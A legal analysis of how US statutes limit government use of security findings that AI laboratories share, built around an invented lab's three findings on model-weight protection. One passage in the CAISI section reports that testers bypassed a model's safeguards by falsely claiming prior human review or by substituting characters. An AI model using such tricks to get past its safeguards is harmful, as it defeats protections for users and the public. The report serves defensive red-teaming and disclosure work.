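# Legal limits on government use of security information that companies share voluntarily

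## What a security assessment of an AI laboratory finds, and who in government may receive it

To encourage companies to tell the government about weaknesses in their computer systems, Congress has limited what officials may do with the information. The two main protections are the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) and the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program (PCII), which is based on a 2002 statute. The 2015 Act protects certain technical information that companies share about threats and vulnerabilities. PCII protects material that companies voluntarily submit to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency in the Department of Homeland Security.

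Congress passed both laws before today's large AI models existed, but the laboratories that build those models now face the decision the laws were meant to address. When security testers find a serious problem, the laboratory can fix it quietly or tell the government, which may know more about the attackers and can warn other organisations. Whether telling the government is wise depends on what the testers found, which officials will receive the information, and what other work those officials do.

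### Why a laboratory lets outsiders test its defences

A trained AI model is a set of files containing numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the files has the model without paying for the research and computing that produced it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, assessed a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its report, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), notes that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well those resist trick prompts. Someone who stole a model's weights would likewise escape most of the developer's safeguards.

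Developers have promised to protect model weights since at least 2023. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the weights "the most essential part of an AI system" and said the companies would invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. Companies at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) made much the same promise and added that they would encourage third parties to find and report vulnerabilities. The 2023 pledge included independent experts in testing AI systems before release, but it committed the companies only to spending money on protecting the weights.

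Outsiders cannot easily judge a laboratory's promise to spend money on security. A laboratory that wants to convince customers, investors or governments that it is secure cannot publish the details, because they would help a thief, but it can let a trusted team examine its security in private. The team might try to break in over the internet, start from an ordinary employee's account and see how close it can get to the model weights, or read months of access logs. The laboratory's own staff could do some of this, but people who built a system tend to miss the same weaknesses they missed while building it. An *assessment finding* is a weakness, or evidence of a breach, that the team discovers.

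### Three findings from an invented laboratory

In this invented example, a large American AI laboratory hires an outside firm to test how well it protects its model weights. The firm reports three findings.

Finding A is a flaw in software that the laboratory and thousands of other organisations use. The software's maker does not know about the flaw, so no patch exists.

Finding B is a permission error that lets too many of the laboratory's staff read the weights. The error exists only at this laboratory, which can correct it without anyone's help.

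Finding C is a set of logs suggesting that an employee copied weights. The logs are not proof, because a badly configured backup or an authorised experiment might produce similar ones. If there is a copy, nobody knows where it went.

All three findings are useful to people who defend systems, and just as useful to attackers. CISA could warn other users of the software in finding A, and other laboratories could check their own permissions for the mistake in finding B. But until the software is patched, anyone who knows about finding A has a way into thousands of organisations. Attackers can be criminals or foreign spies, but also US intelligence agencies, which break into computer systems abroad. *Offensive use* means using knowledge of a weakness to break into a system, whether to collect intelligence or to do damage. A laboratory with foreign customers might fear this use of finding A most.

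Finding C interests prosecutors because copying weights may be a crime. Findings B and C both interest regulators because they bear on whether the laboratory protected its weights as well as it told the public it did. *The Frontier Act* (July 2026), a House bill from Representative Trahan's office, would make that interest explicit. It defines "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and their exfiltration, meaning their removal from the developer's systems. Finding C fits that definition if the logs are accurate. Whether finding B fits depends on whether a member of staff who opened the files through a faulty permission had authority to do so.

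The laboratory still has good reasons to tell the government. An intelligence agency may already know that a foreign service is exploiting the flaw in finding A. The FBI, unlike the laboratory, can demand records that would show where the copied weights in finding C went. The National Security Agency (NSA) both defends government systems and collects foreign intelligence. Senator Ted Budd, who wants more openness about AI testing, nonetheless praised the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

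The government deals with AI laboratories in several roles at once. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", the administration designated the company a supply chain risk. In June, officials told Anthropic to shut off a model because users might get past its safeguards, as a Wall Street Journal reporter explained in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. The directive to Anthropic concerned a weakness in a model's safeguards, not the security of a laboratory's network, but it still gives laboratories reason to ask what officials might do after hearing about a weakness.

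### Keeping a finding secret and limiting its use

The law can protect a finding in two ways, which people often confuse. *Disclosure protection* keeps government-held information from the public, for example by exempting it from Freedom of Information Act requests. A *use restriction* limits what the government itself may do with the information.

A laboratory that gives finding A to CISA needs limits on both who can obtain it and how the government can use it. Even if disclosure protection kept the finding from every journalist and competitor, an official could pass it to an intelligence agency without breaching that protection. The agency could then use the flaw to enter the network of a foreign ministry that runs the same software, and the public would learn nothing. A strict rule that agencies use the finding only for defence would not be enough either, because if anyone could request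 a copy, criminals would soon have it. The use restriction is much harder to check, because the secrecy that keeps a finding from criminals also hides what officials do with it.

Publicizing finding C would embarrass the laboratory and might ruin an innocent employee. But the larger legal risk here comes from officials who read the logs and act on them, and secrecy alone does not reduce that risk.

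### CAISI's agreements with five developers

Most government testing of AI examines whether models can do things like find software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon, and whether their safeguards stop them. Testing a laboratory's defences examines whether an intruder or a dishonest employee could steal the model. A laboratory can do well on the first and badly on the second if, for example, its model refuses every dangerous request but the weights are stored on a poorly guarded server.

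The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within NIST, tests AI models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and five developers now have voluntary agreements with it. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed first. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. CAISI evaluates models before and after release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time NIST announced the three new agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities.

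In this work, testers found that they could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in it, and Anthropic then repaired the weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). This is a finding about a model, and the exercise that produced it would not have revealed findings A, B or C. The agreements also provide for "other research", which might cover a laboratory's own security, but the announcement mentions no such work.

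A laboratory that works with CAISI also deals with several other parts of the government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, some of which can happen in classified settings, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. The administration has since renamed the centre, and its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence community among its partners in evaluations. NIST's announcement of the agreements includes no terms on what those partners may do with what they learn.

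CAISI's position is weak because it has no permanent legal standing, as SecureWorld pointed out, and has had no permanent leader for months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. An assurance from CAISI is less reliable if another office can overrule CAISI or eliminate it in a reorganisation.

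CAISI also publishes much less than it did. In June 2026 administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put a new executive order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI's research be published where possible, in a request his office made public. NIST still released the assessment of the Chinese model on 17 July, but by November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

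The instruction concerned only publication, so it may be less useful than it looks to a laboratory that wants its results kept quiet. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Results could therefore still be shared within the government, while the public saw less of what happened to them.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Two of its provisions might bring information from AI laboratories to the government.

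Section 2(d) required the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and others, and in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and organise their repair and the distribution of patches. Finding A fits this role, but Findings B and C do not, because a patch cannot fix a loose permission or a dishonest employee. The section sets no confidentiality terms or limits on how the information may be used, even though the NSA collects foreign intelligence.

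Section 3 of the order requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Here the order does mention protection, since the government's access must come with "appropriate" requirements on secrecy, security against intruders and insiders, intellectual property, and use.

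That clause is the order's only language on confidentiality or use. It covers the government's access to models, not a report on the laboratory's own network. It also leaves the substance to the framework, which the White House finished by the 1 August deadline but declined to release, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework is unclassified, but its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

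The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Companies that take part can read the terms (AI Now Institute, *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*). The framework may well contain a serious restriction on use, but outside assessors and laboratories that have not joined have no way to find out.

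Two other sections of the order affect what a laboratory risks. Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. An employee who copied weights by ordinary means would fall outside that priority, though other criminal law might still apply. The order offers no leniency to a company that reports an incident. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged.

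In September 2026 the White House added a voluntary pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed. It calls for outside evaluation and review by a committee of each company's board, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates. The commitments focus on how models behave and how companies control them, but a curious auditor could easily come across something like finding B. The published deadlines include no duty to give an auditor's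 findings to the government.

| Arrangement | What it examines | Government bodies involved | Public terms on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Abilities and safeguards of models | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | None in NIST's announcement |
| Order, section 2(d) | Flaws in software, such as finding A | Treasury, NSA, CISA and others | None |
| Order, section 3 | Cyber abilities of models | Treasury, NSA, CISA and others | "Appropriate" requirements, with the details unpublished |
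| September commitment | Behaviour of models and companies' controls over them | White House task force | None among the published deadlines |

None of these arrangements is designed to test whether someone could steal a laboratory's weights. A laboratory that wants to share findings B and C must therefore rely on the 2015 Act, PCII, or its own contract terms.

### Five tests of a credible use restriction

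A laboratory can put the same five tests to any of these promises. A use restriction is credible if:

1. It covers the information. Legal protections attach to defined categories, and a finding outside the category gets nothing.
2. It forbids the use that the laboratory fears. Immunity from regulators is little comfort to a laboratory whose worry is espionage against its customers.
3. It lasts as long as the information is useful. Finding A helps an attacker until nearly every user has installed a patch, and finding C helps a prosecutor for as long as the law allows charges.
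4. Someone would notice a breach. An agency that exploits a flaw in secret has no reason to announce it, so somebody else needs both the access and the independence to look.
5. A breach would cost someone something, such as a prosecutor's evidence, an official's job or the agency's money.

A promise may do well on four of these and still give little protection. For example, a complete ban on offensive use that expired after one month would not protect finding A if the patch took three months.

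The June order's protective language covers access to models, so all three findings fail the first test. The uses it forbids are not known outside the participating companies. Section 3 limits the government's early access to 30 days, but the order does not specify how long any restriction would bind officials who remember what they saw. It creates no inspector and requires no report on how agencies use what they receive. As for the last test, under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its employees, so a laboratory that caught an agency misusing its finding could not sue under the order.

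## Whether the 2015 Act covers a finding

Congress passed the 2015 Act to get companies and the government to warn each other about cyberattacks. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015) that such attacks had cost the country billions of dollars, and cited the destructive attacks on Sony Pictures and the Las Vegas Sands casino company. The committee concluded that fear of lawsuits discouraged companies from monitoring their own networks and sharing what they found. It also blamed the government for classifying too much and keeping useful warnings from the businesses under attack.

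Earlier attempts at a law had failed, and privacy activists objected to the 2015 Act. Congress passed it on 18 December 2015 as part of a $1.1 trillion spending bill, according to *Congress passes long-stalled cybersecurity bill* (2015). Sharing is voluntary under the Act, which gives companies that share some protection from lawsuits and limits how the government can use what they share.

A laboratory gets these benefits only if it shares the kind of information the Act covers. Some of the benefits also depend on who supplied the finding and how it reached the government. The agency that receives the finding has to pass it on, so the laboratory should also know where the finding will go next.

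### What counts as a cyber threat indicator

The Act protects two kinds of information, *cyber threat indicators* and *defensive measures*. Section 650 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" something on a list. The list includes:

- malicious reconnaissance of a network
- ways of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
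- security vulnerabilities themselves
- ways of tricking legitimate users into helping an attacker
- methods of controlling someone else's system remotely without permission
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of what the attacker took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

Most findings from a security test would qualify as vulnerabilities. The Act's definition covers "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control, and security controls include management rules as well as technical barriers. For example, if a laboratory requires two people to approve every export of model weights, but the night supervisor can approve an export alone, that gap is a vulnerability.

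It also doesn't matter whether anyone has exploited the weakness, because the text Congress enacted lists vulnerabilities separately from attacks. The Senate committee described the definition more narrowly, as limited to the techniques and malware that malicious actors use, which would leave out a flaw that only friendly testers have found. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the example of a software publisher that shares a vulnerability it discovered in its own product. The guidance does not have the force of law, but on this point it follows the enacted text closely.

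The word "necessary" excludes much more. The departments warn that the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive may fall outside the Act, although indicators extracted from the drive would qualify. They apply the same reasoning to network logs shared in bulk.

A full assessment report may also qualify only in part. The pages that describe a flaw, the affected systems and the steps to reproduce it should qualify. Diagrams of unaffected systems, notes from interviews about staffing, and the testers' opinion that managers neglect security probably would not. A company can include some background if the finding makes no sense without it. For example, the departments would let a company describe how a system normally runs, or show a user's ordinary behaviour next to the suspicious behaviour.

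The report's recommendations may qualify as defensive measures, which are actions or techniques that detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The departments' examples include a firewall rule and a signature that a company "could" load into its intrusion detection system, so a measure apparently need not be in use already. General advice to hire more security staff is much less likely to qualify.

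The laboratory decides first what is necessary, but officials may disagree later. Under section 1504 of the U.S. Code, the government must have procedures for notifying others when an agency determines that something it received is not an indicator. By then the agency has the information, and the Act's limits on use apply only to indicators and defensive measures. Sending a short technical note on each finding is therefore safer than sending the whole report.

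Two further conditions apply. The laboratory must share for a *cybersecurity purpose*, which means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice give the counterexample of a company that names a hacked competitor to sell its own product. The laboratory must also check each indicator for personal information that is not directly related to a threat, and remove any that it knows identifies a specific person. According to the guidance, a company that fails to do so loses all of the Act's protections for that sharing, including protection from lawsuits.

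### Whether the definitions fit AI

Congress wrote these definitions with ordinary networks in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, updated in May 2026, notes that the Act does not specifically address artificial intelligence. Some observers want Congress to expand the definitions when it renews the law, so that companies know which information the Act protects. Congress could list new kinds of attack and defence, or use more general language that also covers later technologies.

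Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call he could make a good argument that the Act's existing text covers "a lot of what we need for AI" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He still wants Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks, and suggests renewing the law unchanged for a few years while lawmakers work on them.

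In a distillation attack, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The attacker may never break into a system. Section 650 defines a *cybersecurity threat* as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the system or its information, for example by making secret information available to outsiders. But the definition excludes actions that solely violate a consumer's terms of service or licence. Distilling a model through an ordinary consumer account might fall within that exclusion. The argument for coverage is stronger if the attacker used stolen accounts or was a business customer rather than a consumer.

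It is also unclear whether the Act covers every weakness in a model's safeguards. Under the Act, a security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A trick that makes a model reveal another customer's files defeats such a control. It is less clear that a trick that makes a model explain how to build a weapon does so, because the safeguard protects people outside the system. A laboratory has less reason to rely on the Act when sharing this second kind of finding.

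Theft of model weights is much easier to classify. The weights are information stored on a computer system, and the Act covers a weakness that would let someone copy them, just as it covers a weakness in a bank's customer database. Findings A, B and C are all conventional weaknesses of this kind, so the gaps that worry Daniel should not affect them.

### Weaknesses that government testers discover

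The Act's limits on use apply to information "provided to the Federal Government under this subchapter". Under section 1503 of the U.S. Code, those who may provide it are "non-Federal entities", which include companies and state governments but not foreign powers.

Suppose the laboratory in the example invites specialists from CISA or the NSA to test its defences, and they discover finding B themselves. The laboratory gave the testers access, but it did not know about the weakness and so could not have told them about it. On the most natural reading, nobody provided the finding to the government, so the Act does not limit what the government does with it.

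The structure of the Act supports this reading. Section 1502 of the U.S. Code covers indicators already "in the possession of the Federal Government" and requires procedures for sharing them with companies and other agencies. The procedures must include security controls and the removal of irrelevant personal information, but the section does not list permitted uses.

A lawyer for the laboratory could reply that the laboratory provided the information needed to identify the vulnerability. This is arguably true if its staff handed over the faulty configuration file and the testers merely noticed the error, but the argument is much weaker if the testers found the error by breaking in. It is also unclear how the Act applies when an agency hires a private firm to do the test, because a private firm can provide indicators under the Act, but this one would be working for the government.

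Emailing finding B to CISA after the test would not solve the problem, because the Act might cover the email but the testers would still have their own notes and memories. A laboratory that invites federal testers therefore needs limits on use in the testing agreement. Section 1507(g) of the U.S. Code leaves contracts between companies and federal agencies intact, so the Act would not override stricter terms.

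The laboratory is in a better position if a private firm does the testing. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice treat each transfer as a separate act of sharing, with its own conditions. The firm's report to the laboratory is sharing between private organisations. The limits on use begin to apply when the laboratory, a non-Federal entity, provides the finding to the government by sending it to CISA.

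If the firm wants to warn the government itself, section 1503(c) would allow it to do so despite most other laws. But section 1507(g) preserves contracts between private companies, so a confidentiality clause in the firm's contract should still bind it. The laboratory can also restrict what other companies do with an indicator it shares, because section 1503(c)(2) requires non-Federal recipients to respect a sharer's lawful restrictions.

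Section 1503(c)(2) does not require federal agencies to follow a sharer's restrictions, so it does not bind CISA if a laboratory simply writes "for defensive use only" at the top of a finding. The laboratory can, however, designate the finding as its proprietary information, and the departments' guidance notes that Congress expected agencies to respect such claims when they use and share the information.

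### Reporting through CISA or directly to another agency

Protection from lawsuits and limits on the government's use have different conditions. A laboratory can meet the conditions for one and not the other.

Under section 1505(b) of the U.S. Code, courts must dismiss a lawsuit against a private company for sharing an indicator in accordance with the Act. To be protected when sharing with the federal government, a company must normally use the system that the Department of Homeland Security runs for this purpose. According to the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice, companies can submit indicators through an automated feed, a web form or an email to CISA, and they do not need any special wording to claim protection.

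There are two exceptions. A company that has already shared an indicator may discuss it with another agency, such as the FBI, to describe the threat or develop a defence. A regulated company may also communicate with its own federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat. The protection covers only lawsuits over the act of sharing, so it does not cover a customer's suit against the laboratory for weak security.

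The use restriction depends only on whether the company provided the information under the Act. A laboratory that sends a finding directly to the FBI or the Defense Department loses the Act's protection from lawsuits. Having the FBI forward the finding to Homeland Security, even immediately, does not restore that protection. On the departments' reading, the laboratory keeps the Act's other protections because section 1503(c) allows companies to share with any part of the federal government.

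The departments' reading is probably right, though the text leaves some room for argument. Section 1504(a) contains rules for indicators that arrive by routes other than the Homeland Security system, and under section 1507(f) nothing in the Act requires companies to use that system. Someone could still argue that an email to the FBI falls outside the Act, because section 1504(c) makes the Homeland Security system "the process" by which the government receives indicators electronically under the Act, apart from the exceptions. A laboratory can avoid the question by using CISA's web form.

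A laboratory may share a finding through an industry group called an information sharing and analysis centre. If the centre passes the finding to Homeland Security without following the Act's rules, the laboratory keeps its own protection from lawsuits, according to the guidance. But the finding may then have reached the government outside the Act, and the limits on its use might not apply. A laboratory that shares finding A this way therefore depends on the centre to check it properly.

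Companies can also share information outside the Act. Section 1507(a) of the U.S. Code preserves "otherwise lawful disclosures", such as reports of suspected crimes. It also preserves the government's lawful use of such disclosures, even when they duplicate information a company has shared under the Act. Section 1507(f) leaves existing information-sharing relationships as they are.

A laboratory could easily overlook this last rule. Its security chief might send an indicator to CISA through the web form, then describe the same weakness to a contact at another agency as part of a long-standing relationship. The Act limits what the government may do with the indicator sent to CISA. If the conversation was a separate disclosure outside the Act, the second agency can use what it heard in any way that other law permits. The laboratory should therefore decide who may talk to the government about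 a finding, and have them state in writing that they are sharing it under the Act and for a cybersecurity purpose. This statement is not required, but it would make a later dispute easier to settle.

### The seven bodies that receive an indicator

A laboratory may trust CISA and no other agency, but it cannot share an indicator under the Act with CISA alone. Section 1504 of the U.S. Code requires policies to ensure that indicators reach all of the "appropriate Federal entities". Section 1501 of the U.S. Code lists seven:

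- the Department of Commerce, which contains NIST and CAISI
- the Department of Defense, which contains the NSA
- the Department of Energy
- the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA
- the Department of Justice, which contains the FBI
- the Department of the Treasury
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

Indicators that arrive through the Homeland Security system's real-time process go to all seven agencies automatically. Officials may delay or modify them only through controls that the heads of all seven have unanimously agreed on, and these controls must treat every recipient alike. Homeland Security could not, for instance, give a finding to the Commerce Department a week before the Defense Department.

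Choosing another channel makes little difference to which agencies receive an indicator. If a laboratory gives one directly to the FBI, the policies must ensure that it reaches the other bodies as quickly as practicable and without unnecessary delay. In either case, the government may also share it with agencies not on the list.

Congress put one limit on the military's role by barring the President from setting up a second system for receiving indicators at the Defense Department, including the NSA. The President may set one up at another agency after giving Congress at least 30 days' notice and certifying that the system is necessary. The NSA still receives indicators because the Defense Department is on the list. The U.S. Congress' *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* adds that the NSA may help build and run a system at another agency.

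The rule about a second system also matters for the clearinghouse that the June 2026 order directed the Treasury to form. A laboratory that reports a software flaw straight to the Treasury cannot assume it is protected from lawsuits unless it knows that the clearinghouse receives reports through the Homeland Security system, that the President has formally designated the Treasury, or that one of the exceptions applies.

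Every agency that receives an indicator under the Act has to follow the same list of permitted uses. Section 1504(d)(5) allows federal agencies to disclose, keep and use the information "solely for" these purposes, and prohibits any other:

| Clause | Permitted purpose |
|---|---|
| (i) | A cybersecurity purpose |
| (ii) | Identifying a cybersecurity threat, including its source, or a security vulnerability |
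| (iii) | Responding to, preventing or mitigating a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including terrorism or the use of a weapon of mass destruction |
| (iv) | Dealing with a serious threat to a minor, including by investigation and prosecution |
| (v) | Preventing, disrupting, investigating or prosecuting crimes that arise from a threat in clause (iii), or crimes under federal laws on fraud and identity theft, espionage and censorship, or trade secrets |

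A separate provision restricts regulators, and another preserves authorised intelligence activities, so the list alone does not determine what every recipient may do.

### Findings A, B and C under the Act

The Act most clearly covers Finding A, the unknown flaw in widely used software. A description of the flaw and the affected versions is an indicator. The private firm reported it to the laboratory, so the laboratory can provide it to the government under the Act.

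The laboratory should consider how much detail to include. Working code that exploits the flaw may qualify as a method of exploitation, but it would also let every recipient exploit the flaw. If CISA can confirm the flaw from a written description, the code may not be "necessary". According to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice, the automated feed distributes indicators to all its participants after review. That is useful for a list of malicious addresses but dangerous for a flaw that has no patch, so it would be more sensible to call CISA, ask how it will handle the report, and then send the report by email.

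The laboratory can also tell the software's maker directly. Section 1505(b) protects sharing between private companies from lawsuits, and the laboratory can require the maker to keep the flaw secret until a patch is ready. It cannot use the same rule to stop the government from circulating finding A, which the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence will receive.

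Finding B, the permission error, should also qualify. It is an attribute of software, or of the procedure for granting access, that could help someone get around a control on the weights. The laboratory can describe the mistake without naming the staff who had access, since their job titles would normally be enough. Warning other laboratories is a cybersecurity purpose, even if the laboratory has already corrected its own settings. This assumes that the private firm found the error. If CAISI's evaluators had come across it while testing a model, the Act's limits on use would probably not apply.

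It is harder to say whether the Act covers Finding C. The departments' guidance allows companies to share information about unusual user behaviour that appears to indicate malicious activity, and to describe what someone took. The laboratory could therefore share the log entries that show the suspicious copying, some normal entries for comparison, and the name of the model whose weights may be missing, but not months of complete access logs.

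Coverage is less clear if a badly configured backup produced the entries, because nobody stole anything, although the backup might itself reveal a vulnerability. A reasonable suspicion when the laboratory shares the logs is probably enough, because the definition of a threat covers actions that "may result" in an unauthorised effort to cause harm.

The employee's account name is probably directly related to the suspected threat, because investigators could not trace the copying without it. But the departments list information like the employee's performance reviews and disciplinary record among the types that are unlikely to be directly related to a threat, and the laboratory could lose the Act's protection if it includes them.

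The laboratory also has to decide whether it is sharing finding C under the Act or reporting a crime. If it sends the log entries to CISA first, it can then discuss them with the FBI under the exception for indicators it has already shared. If it also files a criminal complaint, section 1507(a) preserves any lawful use the FBI can make of the complaint, and the list of permitted uses does not restrict that use. Even if the laboratory sends the entries only to CISA, they could still reach prosecutors, because the Justice Department is one of the seven recipients.

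## Submitting a finding as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

The 2015 Act suits a short technical note, but the 2002 statute behind PCII may work better for a laboratory that wants CISA to read the testers' whole report, including the network diagrams and the criticism of managers.

### A statute written for vulnerability reports

Congress passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act in November 2002, in the same law that created the Department of Homeland Security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials wanted to know how terrorists might disable power stations, pipelines and telephone networks. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes, so they knew the most about its weaknesses. But they hesitated to describe those weaknesses to the government, because a competitor or journalist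 might obtain what they submitted through a Freedom of Information Act request, or a customer's lawyer might use it in court.

Section 673 of the U.S. Code addresses these fears by exempting a protected submission from the Freedom of Information Act and restricting its use in civil lawsuits. Trade secrets keep their legal protection when a company submits them. The section also limits what federal officials may use the information for. Unlike the 2015 Act, the statute has no expiry date.

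The statute protects "critical infrastructure information", which must relate to the security of critical infrastructure or of a "protected system" and must not customarily be public. The detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006), usually called part 29. Their definition covers "any planned or past assessment" of such a system's vulnerability, including security testing and risk audits. The outside firm in the example produced almost exactly this kind of assessment. The definition also covers actual or threatened attacks, unauthorised access, and past operational problems and their repair.

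Part 29 protects more background material than the 2015 Act, including whatever is reasonably necessary to explain a finding, put it in context or describe its importance. It also does not require companies to remove personal information before submitting a finding, though a laboratory may have other reasons to do so.

### Whether an AI laboratory is critical infrastructure

It is harder to decide whether the report concerns critical infrastructure. Part 29 uses the standard legal definition, which covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

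The government groups critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy and information technology, and AI is not one of them. But a laboratory does not need its own sector to use PCII, because neither the statute nor part 29 makes protection depend on a designation. The PCII program manager decides whether each submission qualifies, and a designation would be strong evidence that it does.

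Several groups want the government to settle the matter. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for AI data centres to become the 17th sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the President to designate the whole industry, including the developers and their model weights. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) applies four criteria that CISA proposed for new sectors:

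- The assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting them would be debilitating.
- Existing rules do not manage the risks adequately.
- The sector would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation.

Meeting these criteria may not be enough. CISA proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy for designation, but President Biden left both off the list in 2024. Officials explained that space was already part of many sectors, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unusual enough. ARI replies that AI has unusual risks, such as the theft of model weights, and no regulator able to handle them. But the objection to space also applies to AI, which is spreading through every other sector.

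Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector is also politically difficult. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead. Industry groups were still campaigning for the designation in November. That month, Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that critics expected it to be used mainly for surveillance of the industry's opponents.

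An AI laboratory might instead belong to an existing sector. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, told a House subcommittee that data centres are part of the communications and information technology sectors, while discussing how Homeland Security supports them. Hayden thinks the government will eventually cover the most advanced models under a new or existing sector. The Department of Homeland Security has also made it easier to add individual companies. In July 2026 it proposed a framework called ANCHOR-CI to replace one that the administration had eliminated the year before, according to *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026). Hayden told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add a company to an existing sector.

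CISA has chosen about 100 companies for talks on strengthening their defences. It started with companies whose work matters most to the economy, public health and national security, then looked for those that foreign adversaries seemed to value most (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). A laboratory that CISA has approached for these talks should say so in its submission.

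Without any of this, the laboratory has to argue that it meets the definition of critical infrastructure. It should explain what would happen if its systems stopped working, because the definition concerns incapacity and destruction. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original model running, so the value of the weights to a foreign government does not by itself make the laboratory critical infrastructure. If the laboratory qualifies on other grounds, the statute covers information about the theft, because critical infrastructure information includes information about a "compromise".

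The laboratory can also argue that it runs a protected system. Section 671 of the U.S. Code defines this as any service, computer system or procedure that directly or indirectly affects whether a critical infrastructure facility can keep working. An AI service could meet this test because of its customers. ARI notes that banks use AI to detect fraud, energy companies use it to maintain the grid, and the US military has used it for targeting in Iran. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, conclude that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure.

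Having an important customer is probably not enough. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters could stop using it tomorrow, but a grid operator might not be able to run its control room safely without one. The definition also says that protected systems include any computer, software program or stored data. Those words are better read as examples of systems that could affect a critical facility, because read alone they would cover every laptop in the country.

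A large laboratory whose models support hospitals, utilities or the military therefore has a good argument that information about the systems serving those customers qualifies for protection. The argument is weaker for a separate cluster used only for research. It is also stronger for a data centre that runs models for critical customers than for one that only trains new models, because shutting down the first would interrupt services immediately.

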